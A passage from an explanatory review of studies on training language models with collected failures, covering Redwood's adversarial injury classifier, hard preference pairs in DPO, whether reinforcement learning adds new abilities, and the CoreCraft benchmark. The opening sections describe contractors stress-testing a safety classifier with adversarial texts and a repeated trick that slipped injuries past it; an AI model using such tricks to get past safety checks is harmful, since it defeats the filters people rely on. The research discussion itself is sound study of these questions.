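Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 randomly generated continuations. The test was too small to detect a moderate improvement, since two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The miss rates were also low more because the classifiers were strict than because of adversarial training. Every version rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. A checker that strict would catch nearly all of the school secretary's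 faulty messages, but would also hold back about a quarter of the correct ones.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) called the team's first announcement too positive. Many contractors had found a simple trick and repeated it, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would confine that gain to the test.

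A colleague also found a glaring failure in about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a character's eyes exploded. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, because the instructions rewarded texts that the classifier rated as harmless, not texts with obvious injuries. The classifier was also small, and at an ordinary 50% threshold it still judged over 99% of held-out tool-assisted attacks harmless, although most of them contained an injury. dmz therefore thinks the project shows that adversarial training doesn't work easily, not that it fails.

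### When the hardest pairs do harm

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found a related problem in preference data for chat models. They trained models on half of a dataset and measured the DPO loss on the other half. A high loss means a model still ranks the pair wrongly after training on the other half. They repeated this with different splits and sorted the pairs from easy to hard.

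Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better after training on the easiest half or so of the preference pairs than on all of them. On one of the two datasets, the harder pairs lowered the models' win rate by 9.4%. The order of the pairs and the learning rate (the size of each training step) made little difference.

One explanation is that the hardest pairs have wrong labels. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, which didn't help. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but many still could be. If half the labels on 1,000 pairs are wrong, reversing them all still leaves 500 wrong ones. Wrong labels on hard pairs would do more damage than wrong labels on easy pairs, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

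The researchers' explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. Results from three sizes of the same model support this. The 3-billion-parameter version did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter version did best with the easiest 81%. Larger models may therefore benefit from training on difficult failures that harm smaller ones.

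The study doesn't show that collectors should discard hard pairs. It used a reward model to score results on 805 general requests, so it didn't test whether the hard pairs helped with hard requests. The filter also tends to remove edge cases. Suppose most pairs in a dataset favour the warmer message, but in a few the curt message wins because only it has the right reply address. A model trained on the rest of the data will rank those few wrongly, and the filter will drop them. Checking the labels on high-loss pairs is safer than deleting the pairs.

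### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model trained on its own responses can learn only from answers it already sometimes gives. Researchers disagree about whether such training can teach it anything new. The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, but preference training on a model's own samples has the same limitation.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter model could solve within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher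 before training than after it.

Some successes over so many attempts could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 rarely solved problems they checked. Training raised both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved.

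An extreme version of this effect can raise pass^k without raising accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, and picks the right one 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. If training makes it always give its more common answer, it will always get the first question right and the second wrong. Accuracy stays at 50%, but pass^4 rises from 8% to 50% and pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as well, so the training did more than make the model repeat its most common answers.

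Two later studies support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems on which a small model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve every problem within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. According to the paper, longer training can also bring modest gains in reasoning.

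In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next words differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

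Forcing the original model to start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain, so the original model must already have had some of the ability. Later words borrowed from the trained model contributed more, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce their effect.

The mixture of the two models also kept more of the original's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A model can therefore become more reliable without losing its rarer solutions, although this method runs both models at every step, which takes too much compute for ordinary use.

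The result also depends on how many attempts the models get. With 16 attempts, the trained model in this study solved 40% of the problems and the original solved 30%, which looks like a gain in capability. But Yue and colleagues saw original models overtake trained ones only after many more attempts.

#### Evidence for new abilities

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the answer is different for models that use tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then counted how many of 100 test questions of each type it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

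On these two-step questions, the trained model solved five that the original never did, and lost one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The result was the same on questions that needed two independent searches. Across both sets, the trained model gained ten questions and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three and lost three.

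The original model may have been able to answer a question even if it failed all 64 attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time will fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time. The evidence for new abilities is therefore suggestive but not strong.

The evidence is stronger for the comparison with imitation. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. On the two-step questions, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating copy never solved, and the imitating copy solved one that the other never did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Since both copies learned from the same questions, how a model is trained on collected failures can matter as much as which failures are collected.

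#### Problems that a model never solves

Reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reinforce when a model fails every attempt at a problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which surveys the dispute over whether this training makes models more capable or only more reliable, cites a proof that common methods make no progress when the starting model can't produce any correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard methods have this limit, but argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond it.

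Another solution is to train the model on answers from another source. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts both were given. Human corrections could do the same where a model always fails, for example if it never asks about the undefined date on the film form.

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training. They don't show what much longer training does to the largest models.

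### CoreCraft

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) measured both capability and reliability on a larger model. CoreCraft is Surge AI's simulation of customer support at a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. Experts wrote a rubric for each task. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, rewarding it for the share of rubric criteria that each response met. Its pass rate on 150 other CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

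They then tested the model on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks such as grading coursework and managing servers. This is a good test of whether the gains carry over, because few of these tasks resemble customer support. The model attempted each task three times. Its pass@1 rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, its pass@3 from 29.6% to 35.2%, and its pass^3 from 9.3% to 17.6%. In numbers of tasks, the change was as follows:

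| Toolathlon tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs | 10 | 19 |
| Solved in one or two runs | 22 | 19 |
| Never solved | 76 | 70 |

The model solved 31% of the tasks within its reach every time before training and 50% afterwards. It also solved six more tasks at least once. Greater reliability alone can raise pass@3, so the six extra tasks may not reflect new capability. In the invented example at the start of this section, a pure reliability gain would raise pass@3 from 55% to 60%.

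A general improvement could account for the whole near-doubling of pass^3. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.36. If the success rate on every task had risen by that factor, pass^3 would have risen by a factor of 1.36³, or about 2.5 (somewhat less in practice, because no rate can exceed 100%).

Mehta and colleagues also point out that the spread between whole runs fell from 2.2 points to 0.6, but three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The model still succeeds on 19 tasks only some of the time, which would normally make runs differ by about 2 points, so the 0.6 figure is probably luck.

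The main weakness is that the paper compares the trained model only with the original, leaving a comparison with simpler tasks or rubrics to future work. It also covers only one model and one pass through the data. The training tasks were a random selection from CoreCraft, not tasks that GLM 4.6 had failed. The experiment shows that training on difficult, varied tasks can improve reliability on very different ones, but not that collecting failures would improve it more than collecting other tasks.

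### Do reliability scores only track general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many tracked it closely, so a better safety score could simply mean that a model was more capable. A better reliability score could also simply reflect greater capability.

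The evidence is mixed. More capable models were also more reliable among the top scorers on *Humanity's First Exam*, but not consistently on Dong and colleagues' reworded prompts or in Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents.

A correlation across many models can't show what one training run did. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on collected failures and another on ordinary data until both reach the same accuracy, then compare their pass^4 scores. If the first copy scores higher, training on failures improved reliability beyond what the rise in accuracy explains. In the invented example, two models both had 56% accuracy, but their pass^4 scores were 46.2% and 24.5%. None of the studies in this section made this comparison.

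A model might stop giving the wrong reply address because it was trained on specially collected data or because it became more capable in general. The cause matters to whoever pays for the data, though not to the school secretary, because if the next general model would have fixed the error anyway, collecting the data only fixed it sooner.

### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because some tests resemble the training data more closely than others. Gains tend to be largest on new examples of the same failures. For example, Li and colleagues' small model improved far more on IFEval, the source of its training prompts, than on IFBench. Mehta and colleagues cite similar evidence that models overfit to IFEval's few types of constraint. Their own training on ComplexConstraints improved results on two outside benchmarks, perhaps because its prompts contained many more types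 of constraint.

The strength of the model also matters. Redwood's classifier was too small to learn from the attacks, and the smallest model that Gao and colleagues tested did best with the fewest hard pairs. A larger model may learn a general rule from examples that a smaller one can only memorise. If so, current models could gain more from collected failures than the older experiments suggest. None of the newer studies described here repeated Kaushik and colleagues' comparison, so this remains a guess.

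The studies also meet different parts of the standard for a fair test:

| Study | Equal amount of ordinary data | Tests unlike the training data | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Not applicable |
| Gao and colleagues | No | General requests only | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | No | Mathematics only | pass@k only |
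| Mehta and colleagues (CoreCraft) | No | Yes | pass@k and pass^k |

The two studies that compared collected failures with an equal amount of ordinary data used models that always give the same answer to the same input, so repeated attempts would have told the researchers nothing. The newer studies tested models whose answers vary, but didn't make that comparison.

The missing control, adding ordinary data instead of failures, probably matters less for gains on the kind of failure collected than for broad gains. In the 2021 trial, adding BERT's failures to the existing questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the adversarial test by 9.5 points. Adding ordinary questions raised it by only 0.4, so extra data alone explains almost none of that gain. On the 12 other datasets, ordinary questions raised the average by 1.1 points, while the failures lowered it by 4.4. A study without the control can't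 show whether ordinary data would have produced an equal or larger broad improvement.
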